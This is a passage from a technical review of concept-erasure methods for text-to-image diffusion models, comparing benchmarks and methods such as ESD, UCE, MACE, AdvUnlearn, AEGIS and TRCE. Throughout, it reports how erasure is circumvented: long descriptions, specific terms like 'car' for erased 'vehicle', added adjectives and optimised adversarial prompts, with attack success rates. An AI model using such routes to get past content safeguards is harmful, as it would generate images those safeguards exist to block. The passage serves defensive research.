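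The prompts for each concept move gradually away from its name. For "cat", they start with "an image of a cat", then use made-up compounds such as "cutecat" and synonyms such as "kitten", then one-sentence descriptions that avoid the word and its variants, and finally longer versions of those descriptions. ChatGPT generated ten synonyms, five short descriptions and five long ones per concept, except for celebrities and artists, which have no synonyms in the test. One description of "dog" refers to a "loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail", and one of Van Gogh mentions starry nights, sunflowers and cypress trees.

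*EMMA* tested whether people could understand the descriptions by having four native English speakers read 94 of them. For each description, the readers chose from five concepts, two of which looked similar to the right answer. They chose correctly for 91% of the short descriptions and 93% of the long ones, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. They made no mistakes on objects or logos but identified only 80% of the artists. These figures probably overstate how clear the descriptions are, because picking an answer from a list is easier than naming the concept unaided.

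The benchmark tests five methods. ESD, UCE, MACE and Concept Ablation edit Stable Diffusion 1.4, while Forget-Me-Not trains version 2.1 to minimize cross-attention to the trigger. Each model generates 30 images per prompt, or 11,850 images from the long descriptions of objects alone. A classifier checks each image for the target, and the erasing score is the percentage of images in which the classifier doesn't find it.

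MACE's score for objects was 98.6 with names and 97.8 with the made-up compounds. It fell to 90.5 with synonyms, 76.4 with short descriptions and 70.5 with long ones. MACE therefore removed the objects from almost all pictures whose prompts named them, but they still appeared in nearly 30% of the pictures made from long descriptions.

### Correcting for the unedited model

The erasing score is flawed because it counts an image without a cat as a success even if the original model wouldn't have drawn a cat either. Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 scores 5.7 on the names of objects and 23.2 on long descriptions, so some of each method's success on descriptions doesn't come from the edit.

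*EMMA* includes the unedited model's scores, so a correction is possible. Subtracting a score from 100 gives the percentage of images that show the target. The reduction due to the edit is then

reduction = 1 − (rate after erasure / rate before erasure)

For objects, the rates are as follows.

| Prompt | Unedited (%) | ESD (%) | UCE (%) | MACE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 94.3 | 10.3 | 17.4 | 1.4 |
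| Made-up compound | 76.1 | 9.0 | 13.2 | 2.2 |
| Synonym | 59.1 | 17.9 | 19.9 | 9.5 |
| Short description | 70.7 | 32.4 | 22.0 | 23.6 |
| Long description | 76.8 | 38.3 | 26.2 | 29.5 |

MACE reduced the rate at which the object appeared from 94.3% to 1.4% when the prompt named it, a 99% reduction, and from 76.8% to 29.5% when a long description replaced the name, a 62% reduction. The 62% is lower than the raw score of 70.5 because it accounts for how often the original model produced the object from the description. MACE's training hadn't explicitly targeted these descriptions, and an edit that affected only the name would not have reduced the rate for them at all.

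The ranking of the methods also changes, with UCE going from the weakest of the three on names to the strongest on descriptions. With UCE, the researchers redirected each object to a general word, such as "cat" to "animal", while with MACE they redirected each object to "sky". A model that draws an animal in place of a cat will sometimes draw a cat, which probably explains part of UCE's poor result on names. MACE's lead on names may come from its adapters, which reduce attention to the trigger's token, which a description doesn't contain. ESD does worse than both UCE and MACE on descriptions of objects in the researchers' own figures, although they write that it also does well.

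Concept Ablation and Forget-Me-Not barely erased objects even when the prompt named them. After Concept Ablation, the objects still appeared in 83.5% of images, although Bui and colleagues had found the method at least 95% effective on objects in their own test. After Forget-Me-Not, the objects appeared in 94.2% of images, compared with 92.7% before. Because both methods erased so little with these settings, their results on descriptions can't be used to judge whether indirect prompts get around erasure.

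The next table gives the reductions for the other three methods in four domains. It omits celebrities because the unedited model rarely draws them from descriptions.

| Domain | ESD: name (%) | ESD: long description (%) | UCE: name (%) | UCE: long description (%) | MACE: name (%) | MACE: long description (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 89 | 50 | 82 | 66 | 99 | 62 |
| Artists' styles | 97 | 59 | 93 | 45 | 95 | 37 |
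| Unsafe content | 63 | 26 | 29 | 15 | 65 | 12 |
| Logos | 77 | 32 | 85 | 27 | 76 | 34 |

Every method does worse on long descriptions in every domain. For artists' styles, the raw scores understate the drop. MACE scores 96.4 on artists' names and 93.1 on long descriptions, but the second score is high mainly because the unedited model produces a recognisable style from only 10.9% of the long descriptions. MACE lowers that to 6.9%.

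Unsafe content is the hardest domain. ESD cut the rate of flagged images from 52.9% to 19.5% (a 63% reduction) when the prompt named the category, but only from 39.4% to 29.3% (a 26% reduction) when the prompt was a long description. When the prompt used synonyms, UCE lowered the rate only from 43.3% to 41.8%, while ESD lowered it to 19.5%.

The ESD figures may understate what the method can do, because the benchmark may have used ESD-x for unsafe content, while Gandikota and colleagues recommended ESD-u for nudity. The benchmark's supplement describes ESD as an edit to the cross-attention layers, as in ESD-x, but lists a parameter count that would fit ESD-u.

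### Why the celebrity scores say little

All three of these methods score above 97 on descriptions of celebrities, higher than in any other domain. The unedited model scores 96.0 on the short descriptions and 92.5 on the long ones. It draws a recognisable celebrity in 89.7% of images when the prompt gives the name, but in only 4.0% when the prompt is a short description and 7.5% when it is a long one.

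The descriptions refer to careers, distinctive traits and cultural impact. Readers who know the person can work out the name, and the four annotators did so 93% of the time. But a list of achievements doesn't specify a face, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 evidently can't produce the person's face from one, so an erasure method has almost nothing to remove with these prompts.

Two of the methods seem to make celebrities appear more often. The rate for short descriptions rose from 4.0% to 9.3% after Concept Ablation and from 7.1% to 14.3% after Forget-Me-Not. Either the edits made portraits resemble famous people more often, or the face detector made more mistakes on the edited models' pictures. Under either explanation, differences of a few percentage points in this domain are weak evidence about erasure.

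A better image generator might give a different result. If a model could draw a particular actor from a list of film roles, researchers could test whether an erased version still can.

### Unsafe images from harmless-looking prompts

An earlier study, *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), seems to contradict EMMA's results on unsafe content. It compared 14 versions of 11 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using I2P and three other sets of prompts, including posts from the message board 4chan. It then divided the prompts that had produced unsafe images by their score from an automatic toxicity scorer, calling those with high scores "explicit" and those with low or moderate scores "implicit".

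The average reduction was only slightly larger for explicit prompts (60%) than for implicit ones (57%). The table shows some of the results, with Safe Latent Diffusion at its strongest setting. AdvUnlearn trains the text encoder against adversarial prompts.

| Method | Explicit prompts (% reduction) | Implicit prompts (% reduction) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 95.0 | 90.7 |
| SalUn | 83.3 | 70.3 |
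| AdvUnlearn | 80.0 | 83.4 |
| MACE | 56.5 | 65.8 |
| UCE | 56.5 | 53.5 |
| ESD-u | 46.5 | 37.2 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 29.1 | 30.1 |

The two studies use "implicit" in different senses. Chen and colleagues call a prompt implicit if it names nudity in neutral language, while EMMA uses the term for descriptions that leave out the concept's name. The small gap in Chen and colleagues' 2025 study therefore shows that offensive wording makes little difference to erasure, but it does not show the effect of leaving out the name.

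The two groups of prompts also came from different sources. The paper's percentages imply about 460 images from explicit prompts and about 3,240 from implicit ones. Roughly four-fifths of the explicit group came from 4chan, and none of the implicit group did. The 4chan prompts average eight tokens, compared with 20 for I2P, so the comparison can't separate the effect of toxicity from the effects of prompt length and subject.

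Forget-Me-Not reduced unsafe images by only 1% over all the prompts, yet it appears to have removed about 30% in this test. This is probably because the test includes only prompts whose original image was unsafe. A prompt that produces an unsafe image half the time is included if its original image happened to be unsafe, and the next image, from a slightly altered model, may well be safe. An ineffective edit can therefore seem to remove many unsafe images. If an ineffective method would appear to remove about 30% anyway, ESD-u's advantage over it is 17 points on explicit prompts and 7 on implicit ones, so the gap between the two kinds of prompt is much larger in relative terms than it appears in the table.

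Chen and colleagues think MACE did better on implicit prompts because it trains on marked regions of images, which makes it less sensitive to wording. But MACE also badly damaged the model in this experiment. On ordinary captions, its images scored 16.4 for CLIP similarity to the caption, while most other methods scored between 23 and 26. A model that follows its prompts poorly will produce less unsafe content from any prompt. EMMA also found almost no benefit from MACE on long descriptions of unsafe content.

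Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) revised their study as *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, for which three people labeled each of 8,015 images from the unedited model for nudity, violence and horror. The 4chan prompts, all highly toxic, produced unsafe images 23% of the time, while the I2P prompts, few of which are toxic, produced them 41% of the time. Many of the 4chan prompts expressed opinions and gave the model little to draw. A filter for offensive words would therefore block many harmless pictures.

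The revised study also shows that some kinds of content depend less on particular words. With several keywords for each theme, UCE reduced both nudity and violence on I2P by about 65%, but horror by only 5%. ESD-u reduced nudity by 64%, violence by 18% and horror by 2%. Horror often comes from mood, lighting and setting, so there is no single object that an edit could remove or word that reliably leads to it. Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the image during generation, reduced horror by 90% at its strongest setting, but with some loss of image quality.

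Erasing all three themes at once was harder still. Given 14 keywords covering them, ESD-u reduced unsafe images by 5%, UCE by 26%, MACE by 34% and AdvUnlearn by 71%. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning methods need settings chosen separately for each concept. ESD-u had reduced nudity on I2P by 72% when "nudity" was its only keyword, so its 5% result reflects a poor match between the method and the task as well as the difficulty of the prompts.

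### Erasing "vehicle" and drawing a car

A prompt can also avoid the erased name by using a more specific term. Someone who erases vehicles presumably wants cars and buses to disappear too, but the method receives only the word "vehicle".

Saha and colleagues tested this with the 79 objects that EMMA uses, grouped into 11 broad classes such as vehicles, animals, food and furniture. They combined each object with sizes, colours and materials, from "a car" to "a small red wooden car", which gave 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total. They then erased each broad class with six methods (ESD, UCE, RECE, MACE, AdvUnlearn and SPM) and checked whether prompts for its members still produced pictures that CLIP assigned to that class. SPM trains a small add-on that acts more strongly the closer a prompt is to the trigger.

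| Erased class | Unedited (%) | UCE (%) | MACE (%) | ESD (%) | AdvUnlearn (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 95.7 | 94.2 | 91.6 | 94.0 | 93.2 |
| Animal | 92.6 | 94.8 | 89.7 | 94.2 | 93.1 |
| Food | 94.3 | 89.8 | 88.0 | 90.1 | 89.7 |
| Accessory | 91.7 | 81.6 | 77.9 | 81.3 | 80.3 |
| Kitchen | 94.5 | 63.1 | 58.9 | 66.1 | 64.9 |

In seven of the 11 classes, the erased class still appeared more than 80% of the time with every method. (The paper gives the number of such classes as six in its introduction and eight in its results section, but its table supports seven.) For example, erasing "vehicle" with MACE only reduced the rate from 95.7% in the unedited model to 91.6%. All the methods had some effect on the kitchen class, perhaps because a kitchen is a place. Removing the room from behind a fork could change how CLIP classifies the picture without removing the fork.

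Web captions usually describe a picture of a car with the specific word "car" rather than "vehicle", so the model can learn to draw cars mostly without the broader term. An edit to "vehicle" therefore changes the response to "car" only to the extent that their vectors overlap. In EMMA, synonyms got past the edits much less often than specific words did, probably because "kitten" and "cat" overlap more than "car" and "vehicle".

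Adding adjectives could also bring the target back. After the researchers erased "bird", the edited models drew no bird for "an image of a bird" but still drew one for "an image of a red bird". Both prompts contain the erased word, but the text encoder gives "bird" a different vector when it follows "red". After the researchers erased each object by name, it still appeared in an average of 23% to 34% of images across all its variants, depending on the method, compared with 93% before. Three models that answer questions about images gave figures similar to CLIP's, so the choice of detector doesn't explain the result.

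EMMA's figures for prompts that name the object are much lower for some of the same methods. MACE left 1.4% of objects recognisable in EMMA's tests, compared with 28.7% here. The prompts with several attributes are one obvious difference, and the teams may also have set up the edits differently.

Saha and colleagues also tried erasing the variants. Models still drew couches after a single edit removed all 63 descriptions of a couch, such as "red couch" and "large couch". Removing the descriptions one after another worked better, but Wu and colleagues later found that long chains of edits can ruin a model's other pictures, so some of that improvement may have come from general damage to the model.

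### What detector errors could change

All these results depend on automatic detectors, which work less well on pictures from erased models. To choose an object detector, EMMA labelled 50 images by hand for each of four objects and three erasure methods. It scored each detector by dividing the number of objects that both the detector and the human labels listed by the number that either listed. For example, if a picture contains a person, a handbag and a backpack, and the detector reports those three plus a suitcase, the score is 3/4.

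The best of three detectors averaged 0.97 on the unedited model's images and 0.68 on the erased models' images (*EMMA*). The other two fell to 0.51 and 0.37. The score counts every object in the picture, so 0.68 doesn't mean that the chosen detector was wrong about the erased object a third of the time. The comparison is also uneven, because the unedited model's images came only from prompts that named the object, while the erased models' images also came from descriptions, which may produce more cluttered scenes.

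Detector errors could explain the gap between names and descriptions only if false detections were much more common in images generated from descriptions. The detector might label a vague, dog-like animal as a dog, for example, but such errors would have to be frequent. With MACE, it found the object in 1.4% of images from names and 29.5% of images from long descriptions.

Schramowski and colleagues put the false-alarm rate of their two detectors for unsafe content at about 9%, and EMMA uses both detectors along with a third. As a rough correction, subtracting 9 points from each rate raises ESD's reduction from 63% to 76% on names and from 26% to 33% on long descriptions, so the gap between them remains. The correction matters more for styles and logos, where the unedited model's rates on descriptions are only 11% and 16%, and a few points of false alarms would change the calculated reductions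 considerably.

Detectors also differ in how many images they miss. In their revised study, Chen and colleagues found that CLIP recognised 48% of the images that people had labelled as horror, while a classifier trained on unsafe images recognised only 16%. The model they chose, which answers yes-or-no questions about an image, recognised 95%. Two papers using different detectors could therefore report very different erasure rates for the same images.

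The choice of prompts also limits the results. EMMA's five short and five long descriptions per concept all come from ChatGPT, and people may describe things in other ways. No finite list can cover every prompt, so *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) calculates an upper limit, valid with high confidence, on how often an erased model will produce the concept from anywhere in a region of embedding space around that concept. In tests on six erasure methods and two diffusion models, success rates on a finite set of adversarial prompts weren't a reliable upper limit. The guarantee covers only the chosen region, though, and a long description that evokes a dog through its context might lie outside it.

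### Newer models

Stable Diffusion 1.4, the main model in all of these benchmarks, dates from 2022. Chen and colleagues noted in early 2025 that version 3.5 was already available and that its different architecture made existing methods hard to transfer. Researchers have since adapted several methods to newer models, but a high overall erasure rate doesn't show how a method handles descriptions unless descriptive prompts are scored separately.

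*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (November 2026) reports overall erasure rates for Stable Diffusion 3. Its method, CeFlune, averaged 96.8%, compared with 31.4% for the unedited model, with only a small loss in how well the images matched their prompts. ConceptPrune averaged 97.8%, but its images matched their prompts much less well. The unedited model's rate is above zero because images can lack a concept even when nothing has been erased. The rate for unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 14.2%.

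Methods for flow-matching models often still define the target by its name. To erase an artist's style, *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) contrasts "a painting by [artist]" with "a painting". The method may also affect prompts that describe the style without naming the artist, but as with ESD, that depends on how far the edit spreads beyond the original phrase.

Fan and colleagues report that *EraseAnything++* keeps erased concepts from returning when the prompt uses a synonym. They attribute this to a training term that ties erasure to the trigger's meaning instead of its particular tokens. Synonyms are an easier test than descriptions, at least for the older methods. In EMMA, objects erased with MACE still appeared in 9.5% of images made from synonyms and in three times that share of images made from long descriptions.

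I2P is also still used to test indirect prompts. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* uses it to test what it calls implicit concept erasure, and finds that formula-based edits are efficient but often unreliable against adversarial prompts. But a single score for the whole set combines results for prompts that name the unwanted content with results for prompts that don't.

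## Training on more than the name

ESD's loss measures error only at the trigger's embedding, and UCE's formula redirects that same embedding. Many later methods keep one of these two objectives but add other inputs to it: inputs that revive the concept, sentences that contain its name, pictures of it, or pairs of prompts for the text encoder. Their developers usually test them on adversarial prompts, but a method that does well on those can still fail on a description that a person would write.

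### Erasing what a search finds

Image classifiers become harder to fool if their training includes inputs designed to fool them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, applied this idea to erasure. Their method, AdvUnlearn, has one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem is to find an input c* that makes the current edited model behave as the original did when given the trigger. The outer problem is to change the weights so as to minimise

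L_ESD(c*) + γ · average of ‖e_new(x,r) − e_old(x,r)‖²

The first term is ESD's loss with c* in place of the trigger. The second, weighted by γ, penalises any change in the model's predictions for a set of unrelated prompts r. After each update, the search starts again on the updated model. RECE also alternates between searching and erasing, but calculates its edits with a formula.

The retention term was needed to preserve image quality. When the researchers erased nudity by changing the U-Net, adversarial training without this term cut one attack tool's success rate from 73% to 43% but worsened FID from 18.2 to 26.5. They then added the term, using 243 prompts of the form "a photo of a [object]" after a language model had removed any related to nudity. FID improved to 19.9, but the attack tool's success rate rose to 65%.

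Changing the text encoder instead gave a much better compromise:

| Nudity erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Part changed | Attack success (%) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | None | 100 | 16.7 |
| ESD | U-Net | 73.2 | 18.2 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.5 | 59.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | U-Net | 64.8 | 19.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.1 | 19.3 |

Zhang and colleagues chose the encoder partly because it has fewer parameters than the U-Net and because Basu and colleagues had found only one causal state in it. Another likely reason is that adversarial prompts differ from harmless ones only in their text, and all text passes through the encoder. An edit there can deal with a harmful input before it reaches the U-Net's many layers. But the table doesn't show how much the inner search contributes. Plain ESD on the encoder resisted the attack even better but ruined the pictures, so the retention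 term may account for much of the improvement.

Changing the encoder's first layer was enough to erase styles and objects. Erasing nudity required changing many layers, and the edited model's pictures matched ordinary captions less well (a CLIP score of 0.290, down from 0.311). At 79 seconds per update, the 1,000 updates take about 22 hours on one graphics card. A faster search takes about three and a half hours but raises the share of attacks that succeed to 29%.

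A publisher can also move the finished encoder to another model without further training. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the encoder cut the attack success rate from 96% to 16%. It helped less in DreamShaper (from 90% to 61%) and Protogen (from 83% to 43%).

AdvUnlearn relies on its search finding inputs that are representative of the other ways to make the model generate the concept. A different kind of attack, which can use embeddings that match no real word, succeeded 39% of the time for nudity, 28% for Van Gogh's style and 36% for churches, compared with 21%, 2% and 6% for the first attack tool.

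All these figures come from optimised inputs. With readable prompts, AdvUnlearn did well in the study by Chen and colleagues, where many prompts still named the unsafe content. But using it to erase "vehicle" had little effect on what the model generated from Saha and colleagues' prompts for cars and buses, which needed no optimisation.

### Changing what the model moves away from

STEREO, a method from 2025, alternates between searching for inputs that revive the concept and erasing them, mainly to collect weaknesses, as Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *VisualErase*. A second stage erases the concept in a single run, using everything the search found. It uses an anchor to limit the damage to other concepts, but neighbouring ones are still degraded.

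Li, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *AEGIS* that the trigger, the word given to the erasure method, is a poor reference point. They compared the model's predictions for "nudity" and four related words. After ESD erased "nudity", the prediction for its closest synonym moved a long way, but those for the other three hardly changed. "Nudity" was too far from the centre of the group.

Their method, AEGIS, therefore replaces the trigger in ESD's target with an embedding c′, which it keeps adjusting so that it stays near that centre:

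target = e_old(x) − η[e_old(x,c′) − e_old(x)]

Training moves the edited model's prediction for the current adversarial input towards this target. If the erased concept were "dog", the model would move away from something like the average of "dog", "hound" and "puppy" rather than from "dog" alone.

AEGIS uses no retained prompts. It penalises the distance between the new weights and the original ones, and corrects the erasure step when the two aims conflict. Let g_e be the gradient of the erasure loss and g_r the gradient of the distance penalty. When their dot product is negative, an erasure step would carry the weights further from the original model, and AEGIS replaces g_e with

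g = g_e − ω (g_e·g_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

Suppose g_e = (−3, 4) and g_r = (2, 0). The dot product is −6 and ‖g_r‖² is 4, so with ω = 1 the corrected gradient is (−3, 4) + 1.5 × (2, 0) = (0, 4). The correction removes the part of the step that led directly away from the original weights and leaves the rest unchanged. Training starts with ω = 0 so that erasure comes first, then gradually raises ω.

Li and colleagues applied every method to the U-Net, including AdvUnlearn, which works better on the text encoder. The last row of the table adds the text-encoder results from the AdvUnlearn paper. Both papers used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the same attack tool, and they report identical rates for ESD, so the figures are probably comparable.

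| Attack success after erasure (%) | Nudity | Van Gogh | Church |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 73 | 36 | 60 |
| AdvUnlearn, U-Net | 65 | 38 | 58 |
| STEREO | 14 | 30 | 28 |
| AEGIS | 8 | 12 | 6 |
| AdvUnlearn, text encoder | 21 | 2 | 6 |

AEGIS is clearly the best of the methods that change the U-Net. Compared with AdvUnlearn in its intended form, it does better only on nudity. Its FID is also better for nudity (17.4 against 19.3) but slightly worse for Van Gogh and churches. A second attack tool succeeded more often against AEGIS than the first, at 12% for nudity, 36% for Van Gogh and 28% for churches. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a different text encoder, the first tool succeeded 27% of the time for nudity, 28% for Van Gogh and 16% for churches.

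STEREO's results differ widely between papers. Xiang and colleagues used the same tool to attack a version of STEREO with Van Gogh erased, and the attack never succeeded, whereas the AEGIS paper reports a 30% success rate. The two papers report similar rates for ESD (32% and 36%), so the teams probably trained or configured STEREO differently.

The AEGIS paper also reports one result for readable prompts. Before running the attack on nudity, Li and colleagues gave the models the same prompts unaltered, all of which had produced nudity in the original model. After ESD, 20% of the prompts still produced nudity, and after AdvUnlearn on the U-Net, 15% did. Adding the new target to these methods lowered the figures to 6% and 1%, respectively. The new target therefore helped with ordinary wording as well as with attacks, at least for a concept with many near-synonyms.

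### Sentences in pairs

A simpler idea is to train on many ordinary sentences. In *Unlearn in Context*, Pham, Truong and colleagues (2026) first showed that one keyword is not enough, because a concept occupies a region of the embedding space and a keyword is only one point in it. They added random noise to the embedding of "a photo of Church" in the unedited model. With a moderate amount of noise, "church" was still among an image classifier's top five predictions for 91% of the pictures.

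But adding varied prompts to ESD makes it more destructive. If training redirects "a dog asleep on a sofa" to "animal", the model can lower its loss by removing the sofa as well as the dog. The method that Pham and colleagues propose, Diversified Unlearning, keeps the context on both sides of the loss:

‖e_new(x, context + target) − e_old(x, context + anchor)‖²

The model is now trained so that its prediction for "a dog asleep on a sofa" matches the prediction for "an animal asleep on a sofa". The sofa appears in both prompts, so removing it would raise the loss. A language model writes contexts like this one, typically 20 per concept. Moderately detailed contexts worked best, and very elaborate ones weakened the erasure.

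The researchers erased five kinds of object at once and used a classifier to check for those five and for five others.

| Method | Erased objects not recognised (%) | Other objects recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 89.1 | 47.0 |
| ESD with varied prompts | 98.7 | 35.0 |
| ESD with paired contexts | 95.4 | 73.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100.0 | 45.9 |
| AdvUnlearn with paired contexts | 98.8 | 73.2 |

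Pairing makes erasure slightly weaker but preserves much more of the rest of the model. It suits methods that train on the model's predictions. In formula-based methods such as UCE, using whole sentences severely damaged the model, because the encoder mixes the meaning of the context into the vectors being redirected. The version for UCE therefore mixes a 0.1% share of related words, such as "a man" for a male actor, into the vectors for the target's name, and adds those words to the preserved list.

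Every training sentence still contains the name. The method relies on the assumption that training on more of the region around the name also covers descriptions that don't use it. The object test can't check this, because all its prompts named the object.

Pham and colleagues tested paired contexts on the video-game character Mario. They wrote a prompt describing a moustached plumber in a red hat and blue overalls, without the name, and generated pictures from 200 random starting points. They report that the pictures resembled Mario less when paired contexts were added to AP, a fine-tuning method that searches for the concepts most in need of protection. The test is narrow because it used only one description of one very distinctive character.

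In a larger Mario test, only one of five groups of prompts avoided the name. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average resemblance fell from 12.7 to 8.6 for AP and from 16.3 to 13.5 for ESD, but rose from 21.8 to 26.6 for UCE. On I2P, detections of exposed body parts fell from 377 to 212 for ESD, from 355 to 172 for AP and from 253 to 196 for UCE. The gain was smaller against one set of adversarial prompts, which still worked about 40% of the time after AP with paired contexts, compared with about half the time after AP alone.

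### The marker at the end of the prompt

The marker that ends a prompt also carries the prompt's meaning, as the puppy test in *MACE* showed. *TRCE* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) made this marker the main target of the edit.

In the first of TRCE's two stages, a language model lists 20 synonyms for the unwanted concept and an opposite, such as "a person wearing clothes" for nudity. The method puts these into 15 sentence templates to make 300 pairs of unwanted and safe prompts. It then applies UCE's formula to the end marker's vector, so that the end marker of each unwanted prompt produces the same keys and values as that of its paired safe prompt. This stage does not target the word vectors for erasure.

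This choice of vector has a large effect on how often the edited model produces nudity. The unedited model produced nudity for 34.7% of the 931 I2P prompts in the sexual category. Editing the response to the keywords lowered this to 22.8%, and editing the response to the end marker lowered it to 5.1%. Across four sets of adversarial prompts, the average fell from 70% to 53% when the keywords were edited and to 10% when the end marker was. A prompt that avoids the keywords still has an end marker, and if the whole sentence suggests nudity, the marker's vector probably reflects that.

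The second stage trains the denoiser on the first half of the denoising steps, when the outlines form. It changes only the self-attention layers and the query matrices, which don't act directly on the text. For each half-formed picture, the frozen original model makes one prediction guided towards the safe prompt and one guided towards the unsafe prompt. The loss is

max(‖e_new − e_safe‖² − ‖e_new − e_unsafe‖² + margin, 0)

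The loss reaches zero once the new prediction is closer to the safe prediction than to the unsafe one by at least the margin. With a margin of 1, squared distances of 2 to the safe prediction and 5 to the unsafe one give a loss of zero, so training doesn't change the model. Distances of 4 and 4.5 give a loss of 0.5. The training covers the model's predictions with the prompt and with an empty prompt, and another term preserves ordinary predictions made without a prompt.

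On its own, the second stage left nudity in 13.9% of the I2P images, because the text kept steering the later steps towards it. With both stages, the rate was 1.3% on I2P and averaged 1.3% on the adversarial prompts. Few other methods did equally well on prompts from real users and on optimised ones. The comparison with ESD in the same test is less informative. ESD left the I2P rate at 31.2%, although Gandikota and colleagues had measured a large drop, so the set-ups must differ.

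Chen and colleagues also erased all seven I2P categories together. The share of images that the Q16 detector flagged fell from 35.6% to 2.0% overall, and from 42.1% to 3.6% in the "shocking" category. MACE lowered the overall share to 5.8%, but its pictures differed far more from the original model's (an FID of 56.3 compared with 12.1).

Like other overall I2P scores, these rates don't show how the method handles prompts that avoid the name, and the test contains nothing like *EMMA*'s long descriptions of dogs or logos. The method also relies on CLIP's end marker, the only token that comes after every word. T5 spreads a prompt's meaning across all its tokens, so editing one marker may have less effect in newer models that use it.

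### Pictures as the definition

A set of pictures can show what a dog looks like without depending on any particular word. Direct Unlearning Optimization (DUO), from 2024, borrows a technique for training models on people's preferences. Each training example is a pair of pictures, one unsafe and one edited to be safe but otherwise similar. Let d_safe be the change in the model's denoising error on the safe picture since training began, and d_unsafe the change on the unsafe one. The loss is

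−log σ(β[d_unsafe − d_safe])

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the loss reacts. The loss falls when the model gets worse at restoring the unsafe picture and better at restoring the safe one. Because the two pictures share a background and composition, their differences mostly concern the unsafe content. An extra term keeps the model's other output close to the original. DUO's developers tested it mainly against adversarial prompts.

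Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) combine pictures with varied wording in TICoE, the method presented in *Beyond Text Prompts*. A language model writes variants of the name, such as "gothic church" and "church tower" for a church. At each update, the method blends their embeddings with random weights that add up to 1, for example 0.7 of one and 0.3 of another, so that training covers the phrases and the space between them. ESD's loss then uses the blend in place of the trigger. The latent in that loss comes from a picture of the concept, which an extra network processes at several sizes to help separate the object from things that share its shape or surroundings.

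When Li and colleagues erased "gun", one attack tool succeeded 2% of the time after TICoE, 20% after ESD and 10% after Co-Erasing, an earlier method that also uses pictures. The attack succeeded against TICoE 38% of the time without the blended phrases and 16% without the processing at several sizes. The 2% may be partly luck, because the rate was much higher when the number of phrases differed from the researchers' chosen setting, at 12% with 20 phrases and 20% with 40.

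Training on pictures can also make erasure less precise when other objects look similar. Guns and cameras, for example, are both dark objects that people hold up in front of them. After Co-Erasing removed guns, a classifier recognised a camera in only 40% of the pictures meant to show one, down from 93%. With TICoE, the figure was 92%. The main tests used direct and adversarial prompts. The paper also shows pictures generated from "A futuristic plasma rifle". This prompt avoids the word "gun", but it is closer to a synonym than to a description because a rifle is a kind of gun.

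VisualErase (October 2026) uses pairs of images to specify what should appear instead of the concept. For Van Gogh's style, Xiang and colleagues made ten realistic versions of each of 100 pictures in that style, keeping the layout and subject the same, which gave them 1,000 pairs. For Taylor Swift they used 50 pairs in which only the face changed, and for nudity they used 109 pairs in which editing software had added clothes.

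Let z be the latent of the original picture and z′ the latent of its edited partner. Training adds noise to the original:

x = αz + σ · noise

where α and σ now stand for the amounts of picture and noise at that step. If the model predicts the noise as e, its estimate of the clean picture is (x − σe)/α. Setting that estimate equal to z′ gives the prediction the model should make:

target = (x − αz′)/σ = noise + α(z − z′)/σ

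The model learns to treat any difference between the original and edited pictures as extra noise to remove. For example, if one entry has z = 1, z′ = 0.2, α = 0.8, σ = 0.6 and noise of 0.5, then x = 1.1 and the target is (1.1 − 0.16)/0.6, or about 1.57. Where the two pictures agree, the target is the real noise.

Training applies this target twice, once with the picture's prompt and once with an empty prompt. Another term makes the model treat the edited pictures as the original model would. The table gives results for Van Gogh's style in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The text-free probe tests whether a model can be made to reproduce the style without a prompt.

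| Van Gogh's style recognised (%) | Prompts naming him | Strongest of six text attacks | Text-free probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 76 | 96 | 76 |
| ESD | 2 | 32 | 60 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0 | 44 | 68 |
| STEREO | 0 | 4 | 46 |
| VisualErase | 0 | 0 | 0 |

FID was 14.7 for VisualErase and 14.0 for the unedited model. The empty prompt accounted for most of the drop in the probe's success rate. Before the researchers added the retention term, the probe succeeded 66% of the time after training with only the picture's prompt, and 2% of the time after training with only the empty prompt. When VisualErase changed only the key and value matrices, the probe still succeeded 46% of the time. When it changed only self-attention, the probe failed, but one text attack worked in 6% of cases. The final version changes both kinds of attention.

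VisualErase seems well suited to indirect prompts, such as a request for a jockey that leads the model to draw a horse, because it changes how the denoiser handles a half-formed picture even when there is no text. But Xiang and colleagues tested it only on a style, one face and nudity, and they didn't test readable descriptions that avoid the name. To erase horses, someone would also have to decide what the edited pictures should show under the rider, and the model would learn that choice.

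### Making two kinds of prompt look alike

*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, August 2026) also trains the text encoder, but it avoids AdvUnlearn's compute-intensive search and finishes training in seconds. It uses pairs of prompts in which a language model has replaced only the target, such as "a horse grazing in a field" and "a cow grazing in a field". A second network, the discriminator, predicts from each token's vector which kind of prompt the token came from. The encoder is trained to make the discriminator fail, while a further loss term keeps the vectors of the prompts without the target close to their original values.

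The researchers justify this with a bound. Let R(target) be the probability that a prompt from the target group produces the concept, and R(safe) the same for the safe group. Then

R(target) ≤ R(safe) + D

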